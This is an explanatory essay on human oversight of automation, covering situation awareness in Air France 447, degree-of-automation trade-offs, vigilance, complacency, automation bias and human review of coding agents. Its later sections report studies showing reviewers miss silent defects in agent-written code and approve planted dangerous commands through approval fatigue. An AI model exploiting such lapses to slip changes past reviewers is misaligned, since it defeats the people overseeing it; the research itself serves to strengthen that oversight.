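The crew lacked situation awareness. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The BEA concluded that the crew never understood they were stalling. They perceived more than they understood. Both co-pilots said early on that the speed readings were wrong, and the one who was not flying noticed the climb and asked for a descent. The flying co-pilot may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast, which would explain why that co-pilot raised the nose and reduced thrust.

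But the crew had not lost track of the flight through inattention. They had just changed course, probably to avoid bad weather, and the co-pilot who would be flying was worried about turbulence. The speed readings were first disturbed about a second before the autopilot disconnected, so more careful monitoring would have given the crew almost no extra warning. Most of what they failed to understand happened after they took over.

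The co-pilots had never practised some of what they needed, so "lost skill" is not quite the right description either. They had no in-flight training in manual handling at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. The BEA thinks the co-pilot who was flying may have remembered a nose-up angle of 12.5 degrees from the stall procedure for take-off, where it would have been appropriate.

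The displays made matters worse. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed but displayed no message about it. The messages that did appear listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The flight director, a pair of bars showing the pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and reappeared on its own, and its bars indicated a climb as the stall warning began. Later the stall warning became misleading too, because it cut out whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. Lowering the nose could therefore set it off again, and raising the nose could silence it. At least twice, the co-pilot apparently responded to the returning warning by pulling up.

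Crews on other flights had lost their airspeed readings in cruise before, which allows a rough comparison. Almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant, and in the events the BEA studied, none carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. Yet none of the known cases had involved a large departure from the flight path. A steep, lasting climb was therefore unusual, even though confusing displays and poor understanding were common in these events.

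That suggests the crew's handling turned a brief instrument failure into a stall, and the displays then helped keep them from recognising it. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier crews did not face the same turbulence or sequence of messages, and startle may explain the first sharp movement better than lack of skill. Still, the crew's lack of awareness looks more like a result of their training and displays than a separate cause.

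### Does "lost awareness" explain anything?

Critics think this problem affects the whole concept of situation awareness. The psychologist John Flach warned in 1995 that the concept invites circular reasoning, in which an investigator decides that a crew lost awareness because they acted wrongly, then explains the wrong action by their loss of awareness. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* cites a review of more than 200 aviation mishaps, which found that lack of situation awareness was the leading cause. But an investigator who knows that an aircraft hit a mountain can nearly always find something its crew did not know.

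Dekker and several colleagues added that situation awareness is a folk model, an everyday notion that renames a problem without breaking it into parts and that no evidence could refute. Dekker also objects when the concept, which was meant to improve displays, is used to judge the people who look at them. In 2013 a Canadian court convicted Karl Lilgert, a ferry officer, after the prosecution argued, by Dekker's account, that he had neglected a duty to maintain situation awareness.

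Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) reply that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance, through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings. They describe awareness as a continuous diagnosis of a changing world, which can be compared with a "ground truth". Where such measurements exist, they answer Flach's charge of circularity. Researchers take a SAGAT score when they freeze the run, before anyone knows how it will end, so a person can score well and still fail, or the reverse. An experiment could also find that automation raises awareness, as Endsley and Kaber's partly did. An accident investigator has no such score, so the charge still mostly applies to accident investigations.

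The evidence that situation awareness predicts performance is weaker than the concept's supporters suggest. A 2019 meta-analysis by Endsley found a strong relationship, but it included only statistically significant positive correlations, which guaranteed a positive result and inflated the average. Other studies have found the link weak or complicated. A weak link doesn't make awareness meaningless, since skill, luck and good automation also affect results, but designers shouldn't assume that operators with higher awareness scores will recover better.

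In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley argues that the criticisms misread her model. She points out, for example, that it includes a feedback loop in which people gather information and act on their surroundings, so it isn't a static mental picture. The model also lists poor displays, complexity, workload and automation as causes of reduced awareness, which makes it a poor basis for blaming the operator alone. The misuse Dekker describes is real, but it comes from citing "lost awareness" without asking what caused the loss.

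Nobody disputes that the pilots of Air France 447 misunderstood their situation, but that did not settle who was to blame for the crash. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that a lower court cleared Airbus and Air France in 2023 because it found imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the accident. In May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Airways reports that the court cited inadequate pilot training and the known risk of icing in the speed probes. The legal fight is likely to continue, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

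### Awareness spread across people and tools

Some critics want to stop treating situation awareness as something inside one person's head. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how airline crews set small markers around the airspeed dial before landing to show when to extend the flaps, so that memory for the speeds is shared across the crew and the dial. Paul Salmon and colleagues similarly treat awareness as a property of a whole system of people and equipment. On this view, researchers should study how information moves between people and equipment, and a test that blanks the displays removes part of what it is meant to measure.

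*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* gives this view some support. It reports interviews with designers and navigators about how people take control from automated ships. Endsley's model came up independently in four of the nine interviews with designers, but the navigators did not mention situation awareness or divide their decisions into its stages. This does not refute the model, since people can use a skill without having a theory of it, but designers who rely on the model alone may overlook how navigators work.

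Endsley answers that displays and documents are sources of awareness but cannot have any themselves: "Inanimate objects do not have 'awareness'". She worries that if they were counted as aware, a system could be judged sufficiently aware whenever the necessary information existed somewhere in it. On Air France 447, for example, the computers had registered that the airspeeds disagreed, but the pilots had not been told. Salmon's approach can also handle this case, by tracing where the information stopped, and it leads to the same repair as Endsley's, a clear message in the cockpit.

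Salmon and Endsley differ more over what to test. At the online shop, an old incident report might record that the bank sometimes loses its replies. Someone following Salmon would check whether that report reaches the agent when it writes the code and the engineer when the alarm goes off. Someone following Endsley would stop a simulated outage and ask the engineer what is causing the double charges. The shop could use both tests, because a report can reach the engineer's screen and still go unread.

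## How much to automate: routine gains against losses when automation fails

Experiments on situation awareness often compare people working with more automation to those working with less. To pool these experiments, or to advise a company on how much to automate, researchers need a rule for deciding which of two systems automates more. They usually use the degree of automation, the measure that combines stages and levels.

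### Ranking systems by degree of automation

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues set out three rules for ranking systems by degree of automation. Other things being equal, a system ranks higher if it works at a higher level within the same stage, works at a later stage, or combines higher levels with more stages. The table applies these rules to tools the online shop might buy for its payments service.

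| What differs | Tool A | Tool B | Which automates more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Lists five possible causes of a fault | Names one cause | B |
| Stage | Names one cause | Names one cause and recommends one repair | B |
| Both | Lists five possible causes | Names one cause and writes the repair | B |
| Level against stage | Names one cause but suggests no repair | Lists five possible repairs but leaves the diagnosis to the engineer | The rules give no answer |

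In the last row, tool A has more authority than tool B, but at an earlier stage. Ranking them would require a common scale for levels of authority and stages, and nobody has one. None of the experiments that Onnasch and colleagues pooled made such a comparison, so the shop can't use their results to determine which tool would leave its engineer better prepared for a failure.

Whole jobs are harder to rank by level of automation than single tools. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning describe trying to verify experts' ranking of six nuclear plant scenarios. They counted how often automatic controllers, protections and programs acted, how long they ran, and how often operators had to do the work by hand. They could justify almost any ranking, depending on the formula they used.

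Some practitioners have stopped ranking automation by level. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report on airlines whose policies set out a fixed hierarchy of automation levels. Several airlines abandoned the hierarchy after finding that pilots combine the autopilot, automatic thrust and other features in ways that don't fit a single ranking. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. Laboratory experiments avoid most of these difficulties because researchers can vary one tool while keeping the task the same.

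### What eighteen experiments found

Onnasch and colleagues used the ranking to test a trade-off known as the lumberjack effect. A higher degree of automation should improve routine performance but worsen performance when the automation fails. It should also reduce workload and situation awareness. Wickens (2021), in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, compares working automation to a standing tree and its failure to the tree's fall.

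Onnasch and colleagues found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes, so they ranked the degrees of automation instead. For example, if people perform significantly better with high automation than with medium or low, and medium and low do not differ significantly, high automation ranks first and the other two tie.

For each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if every increase in automation goes with better performance, −1 if every increase goes with worse performance, and 0 if neither pattern is more common. In the example, performance is better with more automation in two of the three pairs of conditions and the third is a tie, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about .82. They then averaged the values across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero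 in the direction they had predicted.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Performance on return to manual work | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

The routine benefit is well supported, but the evidence for the costs is much thinner. It relies on one-tailed tests, which are easier to pass because they count only effects in the predicted direction. But more automation can also raise awareness, as it did in two of the 11 experiments. Two-tailed tests, which allow for effects in both directions, would double the p-values to about .06 for return to manual work and .10 for awareness, both above the usual threshold of .05.

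Tau also does not measure the size of an effect, so an average of −.337 does not mean that people performed a third worse after a failure. Differences that were not statistically significant were counted as ties, so a small experiment that missed a real effect looks the same as a large one that found none.

Comparisons within the same experiment are more persuasive. In all but one of the experiments that measured both routine and failure performance, tau was more favourable for routine performance. The exception was a study of air traffic controllers, where tau was zero for both. This supports a difference between the two, though some of the experiments showed no loss after failures.

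### The line between analysis and action

Onnasch and colleagues suspected that the most important step in automation is from analysing information to selecting an action. Six of the experiments compared systems on either side of this step. In these, the average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for return to manual work, a much sharper trade-off than in the full set.

Their explanation is close to the passive processing that Endsley and Kiris proposed. It draws on the generation effect, the finding that people remember material better when they produce it themselves. The payments engineer would lose more if the agent went from naming the cause of a fault to also deciding on the repair than if it went from listing five possible causes to naming one.

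But only two of the six experiments reported how people performed after a breakdown, so the −.90 is an average of two numbers. Onnasch and her colleague Dietrich Manzey co-wrote both studies. The team also found the pattern by searching the data afterwards for factors that might strengthen the trade-off. They checked training, experience, the number of tasks and the displays too, and none of these made a clear difference. Trying several factors raises the chance that one will fit by luck, so the boundary needs a study designed to test it.

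Onnasch and colleagues found no medium level of automation that gave most of the benefit without the losses when automation fails, although earlier work by Endsley and Kiris had suggested there might be one. Onnasch and colleagues advised keeping operators at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual work is a serious concern.

### When does more automation pay?

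How much to automate depends on how often the automation fails and how much more each failure costs than it would with less automation. Rank correlations measure neither, so even a well-established trade-off would not settle the question. Suppose the shop is deciding whether its agent should write repairs or only diagnose faults. With invented figures, letting it write repairs saves 1 unit of cost on every change that goes well, but each failure costs 200 units more because the engineer takes longer to understand code that someone else wrote.

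If *p* is the share of changes that fail, the extra automation pays when:

(1 − *p*) × 1 > *p* × 200

This holds when *p* is below 1/201, or just under 0.5%. Over 1,000 changes, the shop gains 997 units and loses 600 if three fail, but gains 995 and loses 1,000 if five fail.

The shop would find it hard to tell which side of that line it was on. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of completing 600 changes without a failure. A few months without one would therefore be weak evidence that the arrangement's gains outweigh its losses.

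The extra loss from each failure can also change with use. For example, a better agent might cut the failure rate from 0.4% to 0.2%, but the engineer, now less practiced, might take so much longer over each failure that the extra loss rises from 200 units to 500. The average gain per change would then fall from about 0.2 units to slightly below zero, even though the agent fails less often. The shop can also reduce this loss. If a switch that stops automatic retries limits it to 50 units, the extra automation gives a net gain until nearly 2% of changes fail.

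A business can judge automation by its average results when it can absorb the failures, as the shop probably can if it has to refund some double charges. Averages are a poor guide for an aircraft or a reactor, where one failure may do harm that no amount of routine gain can offset.

### A test with licensed nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the lumberjack effect applies to skilled people doing complicated work. They pointed out that only four of the 18 pooled experiments had used anyone other than students. Of those four, only the study of air traffic controllers measured return to manual work, and it found no significant effect. These studies are only weak evidence against the trade-off, because some were very small. One had six participants and another had three in each automation condition.

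Two experiments on automated procedures in nuclear control rooms gave Jamieson and Skraaning better evidence. In one, run at a French simulator in 2002, the participants were mostly engineers working alone. Jamieson and Skraaning report that automation made routine work more efficient and had no significant effect on workload, awareness or how well participants performed when the automation failed. This apparent benefit without a loss may not hold for control-room crews, who work together.

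The other experiment used eight licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the operation of a whole plant. The crews worked with a computerised procedure system at four degrees of automation, from fully manual to highly automated. They began with a routine test of the valves that relieve pressure in the reactor. One valve stuck open, and the procedure system could not move to its next step. The crew was supposed to close a separate block valve to stop the plant losing coolant. Later disturbances in the run exposed the same fault again.

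In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) found that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They found no significant effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with the fault. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

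Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five objections:

1. The valve failed, but the procedure system whose automation the researchers varied did not.
2. The awareness measure asked operators how important various readings were, which is not the same as knowing their current values.
3. Operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports too little weight.
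4. Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a real difference in performance.
5. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine gains with losses after failures.

The objection about the valve matters most. A procedure system that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, just as a sound coding agent might help an engineer deal with a bank that loses its replies. To test the lumberjack effect, Wickens and colleagues wanted the procedure system itself to disappear or make a mistake, such as recommending a wrong step. Their distinction between a broken valve and a failed procedure system doesn't quite fit this experiment, because the stuck valve also stopped the automated procedure. But a system that stops is easier to notice than one that carries on with a wrong step.

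Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70), which weakens the objection about sample size. They also complained of a double standard, since the 2014 meta-analysis had included indirect signs of awareness, such as failing to respond to a fault. Their criticism of the meta-analysis is fair, but a questionnaire about which readings matter, completed after the run, still does not show that the crew knew at the time that the valve was open.

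The operators' own reports are difficult to interpret. Operators unfamiliar with a new system may say they feel out of the loop even when they would cope well, but experienced operators may also notice a problem that the performance of eight crews did not reveal. A clearer limitation is that the study did not measure routine performance, so it cannot show whether automation gave these crews a benefit to weigh against any losses when it failed.

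The experiment shows that more automation does not necessarily make trained crews worse at handling a fault in the plant. It did not test whether they would do equally well after the procedure system misled them.

### What counts as an automation failure?

The dispute over the valve led to a wider one about what "failure" means. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that narrow and broad definitions both cause problems. A narrow definition counts only faults in the automation itself. By that definition, the autopilot of Air France 447 did not fail, because it disconnected as designed. That is a difficulty for a theory that people use to explain such accidents.

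A broad definition of automation failure includes anything the automation does that its operator did not expect. This makes the reasoning circular, because if a misunderstanding is enough to make an event a failure, researchers learn very little from finding that people misunderstand events during failures.

Skraaning and Jamieson propose three categories in between:

- **Elementary failures** are isolated faults in the automation, such as a coding agent that crashes halfway through an edit.
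- **Systemic failures** arise from the way automation depends on other parts of a system. On the 737 MAX, for example, a bad sensor reading triggered software that then pushed the nose down as designed.
- **Human-automation interaction breakdowns** come from a poor fit between the design and the people using it, as when an agent switches from the bank's test system to the live one without making the change clear.

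Most experiments cover only a small part of this range. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and found only two that used systemic failures. If people respond differently to a sensor that misleads the automation than to automation that stops, we may learn little from the other studies about many real accidents.

The categories overlap, however. The double charges at the online shop could belong to all three, because the agent wrote faulty code, the fault had no effect until the bank lost a reply, and the engineer approved the change without seeing that the agent had made a choice about keys. As of 2024, researchers had also not shown that operators respond differently to each category, so for now the scheme is more useful for designing varied experiments than for predicting what an operator will do.

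In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Mumaw argues instead that human-factors specialists should focus on whether the interface shows the crew what the automation is doing. Pilots need this information whether the automation has broken or is working as designed in a situation where its behaviour is dangerous. This approach avoids arguments about whether the automation really failed, but it gives experimenters less help in deciding which events to simulate.

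### Two experiments from 2025

Newer experiments have tested automation that makes mistakes, as Wickens and colleagues wanted, though in simulated air traffic control rather than with nuclear crews. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students keep aircraft apart. For half the students, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would come too close. For the other half, it found the conflicts and resolved them by sending one aircraft higher. The two systems were therefore on opposite sides of the proposed line between analysis and action.

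Each system missed the same six of 30 conflicts. Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts their system missed, but they did not resolve significantly fewer. Students with the lower degree raised more false alarms. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness or how well students handled routine conflicts, so the experiment supports only one part of the trade-off, that people respond more slowly to failures when more is automated. Twelve seconds could matter a great deal when two aircraft are converging, but far less when an engineer has an afternoon to review a change.

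In another 2025 experiment in simulated air traffic control, from the University of Western Australia, each of the 192 participants encountered just one automation failure. Among people who had only one kind of automation, the share who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher when the highlighting failed than when the conflict-resolution system failed. On the simplest reading of the lumberjack effect, the highlighting should have been safer because it automates less.

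The researchers think participants relied on the highlights to decide where to look, and so paid little attention to a conflict that wasn't highlighted. Griffiths and colleagues found no similar disadvantage for highlighting, perhaps partly because their students met six failures and had a chance to learn that the highlights were incomplete, while participants in the other experiment met only one failure.

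Some participants in the second experiment had both kinds of automation. When only the conflict-resolving system failed, the highlighting still marked the aircraft that system had missed. These participants noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had only the conflict-resolving system, and fewer of them missed it. But when both systems failed together, more people missed the failure than when the conflict-resolving system failed on its own.

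If this result extends to code review, a low degree of automation would not be enough to protect the online shop. A tool that only highlighted risky lines would leave every decision to the engineer, but an engineer who had come to read only the highlighted lines would miss the faulty payment key if the tool failed to mark it.

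## Complacency and automation bias

An engineer who relies on a tool's highlights could miss the faulty payment key in several ways. Their attention may have faded after an hour of reviewing, which psychologists call a vigilance decrement. Or, after months of good highlights, they may have decided that the other lines weren't worth reading. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant, so the engineer was complacent if those lines did deserve a look. Or they may have looked at the line and taken the missing highlight as a sign that it was safe. This is automation bias, which means acting on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, in place of other available evidence.

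The shop has the same double charges in each case, but the remedies differ. A break restores attention that has faded, but it does little for an engineer who never meant to read the line.

### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British aircrews hunted German submarines in the Bay of Biscay by watching radar screens for small blips. Although they were well trained and had every reason to care, they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his clock test, a pointer moved around a dial in regular steps, and participants had to report its rare double steps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments, at least half of the decline usually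 came in the first fifteen minutes.

Bainbridge drew on this research in her argument about monitoring. Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline in vigilance. A half-hour break, feedback on performance or even a telephone call could reduce or remove it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field's first 75 years.

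Researchers still disagree about what gets worse. People may lose some of their ability to tell a double step from a single one, or they may keep that ability but want to be surer before they report anything. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as correct detections, or hits. It measures sensitivity as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose someone starts by catching 80% of the double steps and raising a false alarm on 5% of the single ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. An hour later they catch only 70%. If their false alarms have halved to 2.5%, d′ is still about 2.5, and they have only become more reluctant to report. If their false alarms are still at 5%, d′ has dropped to about 2.2.

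False alarms often fall during a watch, which suggests that people become more reluctant to report a signal. But in many experiments false alarms are so rare from the start that they can hardly fall. In 2016 Thomson and colleagues argued that growing reluctance can then look like lost sensitivity. Critics replied that the group had ignored much of the older evidence. A third possibility is that people stop attending for a while, which lowers both hits and false alarms.

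Some of the reluctance to report signals may be reasonable. *The vigilance decrement* describes Craig's analysis of 30 studies, which found that people tend to overestimate how common the signals are at first, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. On this account, some of the apparent decline in attention is due to learning.

Reviewing code has little in common with the clock test, because the engineer reads something new each time, makes a decision and can take breaks. The vigilance decrement would matter more if the shop asked the engineer to watch the agent work for an hour in case it did something dangerous.

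### Complacency and competing tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that people check automation less well when it behaves consistently. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. In the main task they steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants the system's detection rate stayed constant, at about 88% in one version and about 56% in another. For others it alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

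The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. People whose automation alternated in reliability caught roughly four in five of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose automation stayed constant caught about a third. Some people in the constant group had the less reliable version, so a tendency to stop checking highly reliable machines does not fully explain the result. Changes in reliability may have kept participants aware that the system could fail.

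When monitoring was the only task, people did it very well, and changes in reliability made no difference. Participants missed malfunctions when they were also steering and managing fuel. Complacency therefore differs from the vigilance decrement, since Mackworth's participants got worse with nothing else to do. The payments engineer, who reviews changes between meetings and their own coding, resembles the participants who had other tasks.

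*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents a learning model, built from simple connected units, that reproduces the basic complacency effect, the benefit of variable reliability, and the effect of occasionally handing the task back to the operator. This doesn't prove that people learn the same way, but it shows that researchers can explain these results without assuming that operators are lazy or overconfident.

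In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research and explained complacency by how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks shifts attention from the automated one, which usually works without it, to the manual ones, which will go wrong without it. When nothing bad follows, they check the automated task a little less the next time. Noticing a failure makes them check more, at least for a while.

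Expertise does not prevent complacency. In a 1998 study, pilots with an average of about 440 flight hours caught more automation failures than people who had never flown, but both groups showed complacency. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air traffic controllers used a device that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the device missed a conflict near the end of the simulation, considerably fewer controllers spotted it than when they had worked without the device. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that more practice with a system does not cure complacency. Letting trainees experience real failures seems to help more than warning them that failures are possible.

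### Automation bias

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's advice even though other available evidence shows the advice is wrong. The engineer makes an omission error if the highlighting tool marks nothing and they approve the faulty key. They make a commission error if the agent says that repeated attempts are safe and they accept this with the bank's instructions open in another window.

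Parasuraman and Manzey describe an experiment in which pilots in a simulator received a false automated warning of an engine fire. Although their other instruments showed a healthy engine, every pilot shut it down. Afterwards, the pilots insisted that such a warning alone would only make them reduce an engine's power to idle, not shut it down.

Many omission errors result from complacency, because a person who isn't checking relies on the machine to signal problems. Parasuraman and Manzey therefore regard complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same effect on attention. The overlap is incomplete, because some people who make commission errors have looked at the contradicting evidence, and more checking would not have prevented their errors. They followed the advice anyway because they either did not take in the evidence or gave it too little weight.

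Adding a second person may not help either. In studies of cockpit crews and other teams, pairs were about as prone to these errors as individuals. Requiring two approvals may therefore not fix weak reviews at the online shop, particularly if both engineers start from the agent's summary of the change.

### When is it reasonable not to check?

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators divide their attention, objected in the early 2000s that experiments like the 1993 one do not show complacency. A missed failure shows only that the person was not looking at the right moment. Somebody with three tasks has to look away from each some of the time, so even a person who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. Before calling anyone complacent, a researcher has to work out how often they should have looked, and for a system that rarely fails, that may not be often.

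*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns penalties to the ways people can divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then calculates the best strategy, which is the same however reliable the automation is. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. The result depends on the penalties the model assumes, and these people still missed more failures, but it weakens the claim that they missed them because they had grown complacent.

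The same question arises when the shop decides whether its engineer should check every change. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes, 1% of the agent's changes contain a serious error, and each error that reaches customers costs 1,800 minutes of work to put right. The expected saving from one check is

error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches × loss per error

| Share of errors caught | Expected saving | Cost of the check | Worth it? |
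|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.01 × 0.40 × 1,800 = 7.2 minutes | 10 minutes | No |
| 70% | 0.01 × 0.70 × 1,800 = 12.6 minutes | 10 minutes | Yes |

With these invented figures, checking is worthwhile once the reviewer catches more than about 56% of errors. An engineer who catches 40% and stops checking is therefore not complacent by Moray's standard, because the check is too ineffective to be worth doing. The shop could do better by changing the check to a five-minute test that simulates a lost reply from the bank, which would be worth running even if it caught only 40% of serious errors.

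If the agent improves and only 0.5% of its changes contain errors, the reviewer who catches 70% of errors saves only 6.3 minutes for every 10 spent reviewing. It is reasonable to check less as agents improve, and this probably accounts for some of the decline in human review.

But Moray's standard is hard for engineers to apply. The calculation needs an error rate, which engineers learn largely by checking. An engineer who stops checking will find out about a rise in errors only when customers complain. The engineer who spends the 10 minutes also may not be the person who deals with the 1,800. And the calculation leaves out what the engineer learns about the payments service by reading the code, which may matter later in an emergency.

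### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

The value of human review depends heavily on how many errors reviewers catch. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured this in an experiment with a coding agent. Thirty-six people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, completed six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with an error that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a silent defect, which was wrong but still passed the checks, like the shop's double-charging code. Participants knew from the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

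They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Moray's objection might apply here, because participants had little at stake and one said that the tasks did not seem worth much effort, so light checking might have been a fair choice. But a person who knowingly skips a check should be unsure whether the code works, and most of these participants were confident that it did. Their confidence ratings were nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so the ratings were almost useless for judging whether the code was right.

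Nor had most participants skipped checking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28. The largest drop was between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Five times, participants produced evidence of a defect but did not understand what it meant, a problem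 that more checking would not have fixed.

Beginners fixed about 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely used them. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, but this doesn't show that checking more slowly helps, because repairing a defect also takes time.

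The experiment also suggests that a failure may keep people alert only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24, or 50%. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11, or 9%. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which people check more after a failure and then gradually less as successes follow. It might also help explain why variable reliability kept people alert in the 1993 study, since periods of low reliability soon returned.

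But the 9% comes from only six people, and two more fixes would have tripled it. The silent defects also differed in difficulty. Participants fixed 8% of the hardest and 75% of the easiest. The gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty (p = .020), but they found no overall difference between silent defects that came before a visible failure and those that came after one. They call the result suggestive, and a larger experiment could easily overturn it.

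The improvement between rounds is based on more data. After the first round, participants saw how well their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to go beyond the required checks, but they recognised more of the defects. Feedback had also helped Mackworth's participants. Practice may explain some of the gain, though, and one participant began to suspect that the tasks contained traps.

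The agent's first version was wrong in two-thirds of these tasks, far more often than in the invented payments service example, so people would probably have less reason for suspicion in real work. But an engineer whose mistakes could charge real customers twice has more reason to look carefully. The 39% is therefore a poor estimate of how many defects professional reviewers catch. The more useful finding is that people can run several checks, feel sure of the result and never test the thing that is wrong.

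### Approval fatigue

Many coding agents ask permission before some actions, such as running a command that deletes files. An engineer may answer dozens of these requests in an afternoon. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, discuss the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving requests but stop paying close attention to them. They argue that companies leave nearly all oversight to users and give them few means of doing it well. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, while the user is trying to do their own job.

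Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. A better test is whether people stop a dangerous one. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it.

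Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like Mackworth's decline, but fatigue cannot be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they were already approving about 83% of them near the start. Complacency fits that early figure better. Craig's account of vigilance may also explain part of the fall in refusals, because people learn from each harmless request that harmful ones are rare.

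Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, which probably made them less careful. Some of the fall may have occurred because people who approved requests quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests. Even so, 13.6% is so low that real users could do several times better and still let most dangerous commands through.

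Users respond differently when the agent shows them a plan before starting work, and Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of plans. Perhaps people think harder about plans because they see fewer of them and each one affects the whole job. But users can also reject a plan because they want something else built, so the figure does not show that they are better at spotting danger. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, although a plan may not mention small choices such as the payment key.

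## Skills that fade and skills that never form

An engineer who reads every line may still approve the faulty payment key because they don't know what the key is for. Working with AI may cause engineers to forget such knowledge or never learn it. But an engineer who does badly when the AI is unavailable may know everything they need and just take an hour to readjust to working without it.

### Three explanations for the same bad night

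Suppose the coding agent is unavailable when the double charges begin at two in the morning, and three engineers at the online shop each take far too long to find the cause.

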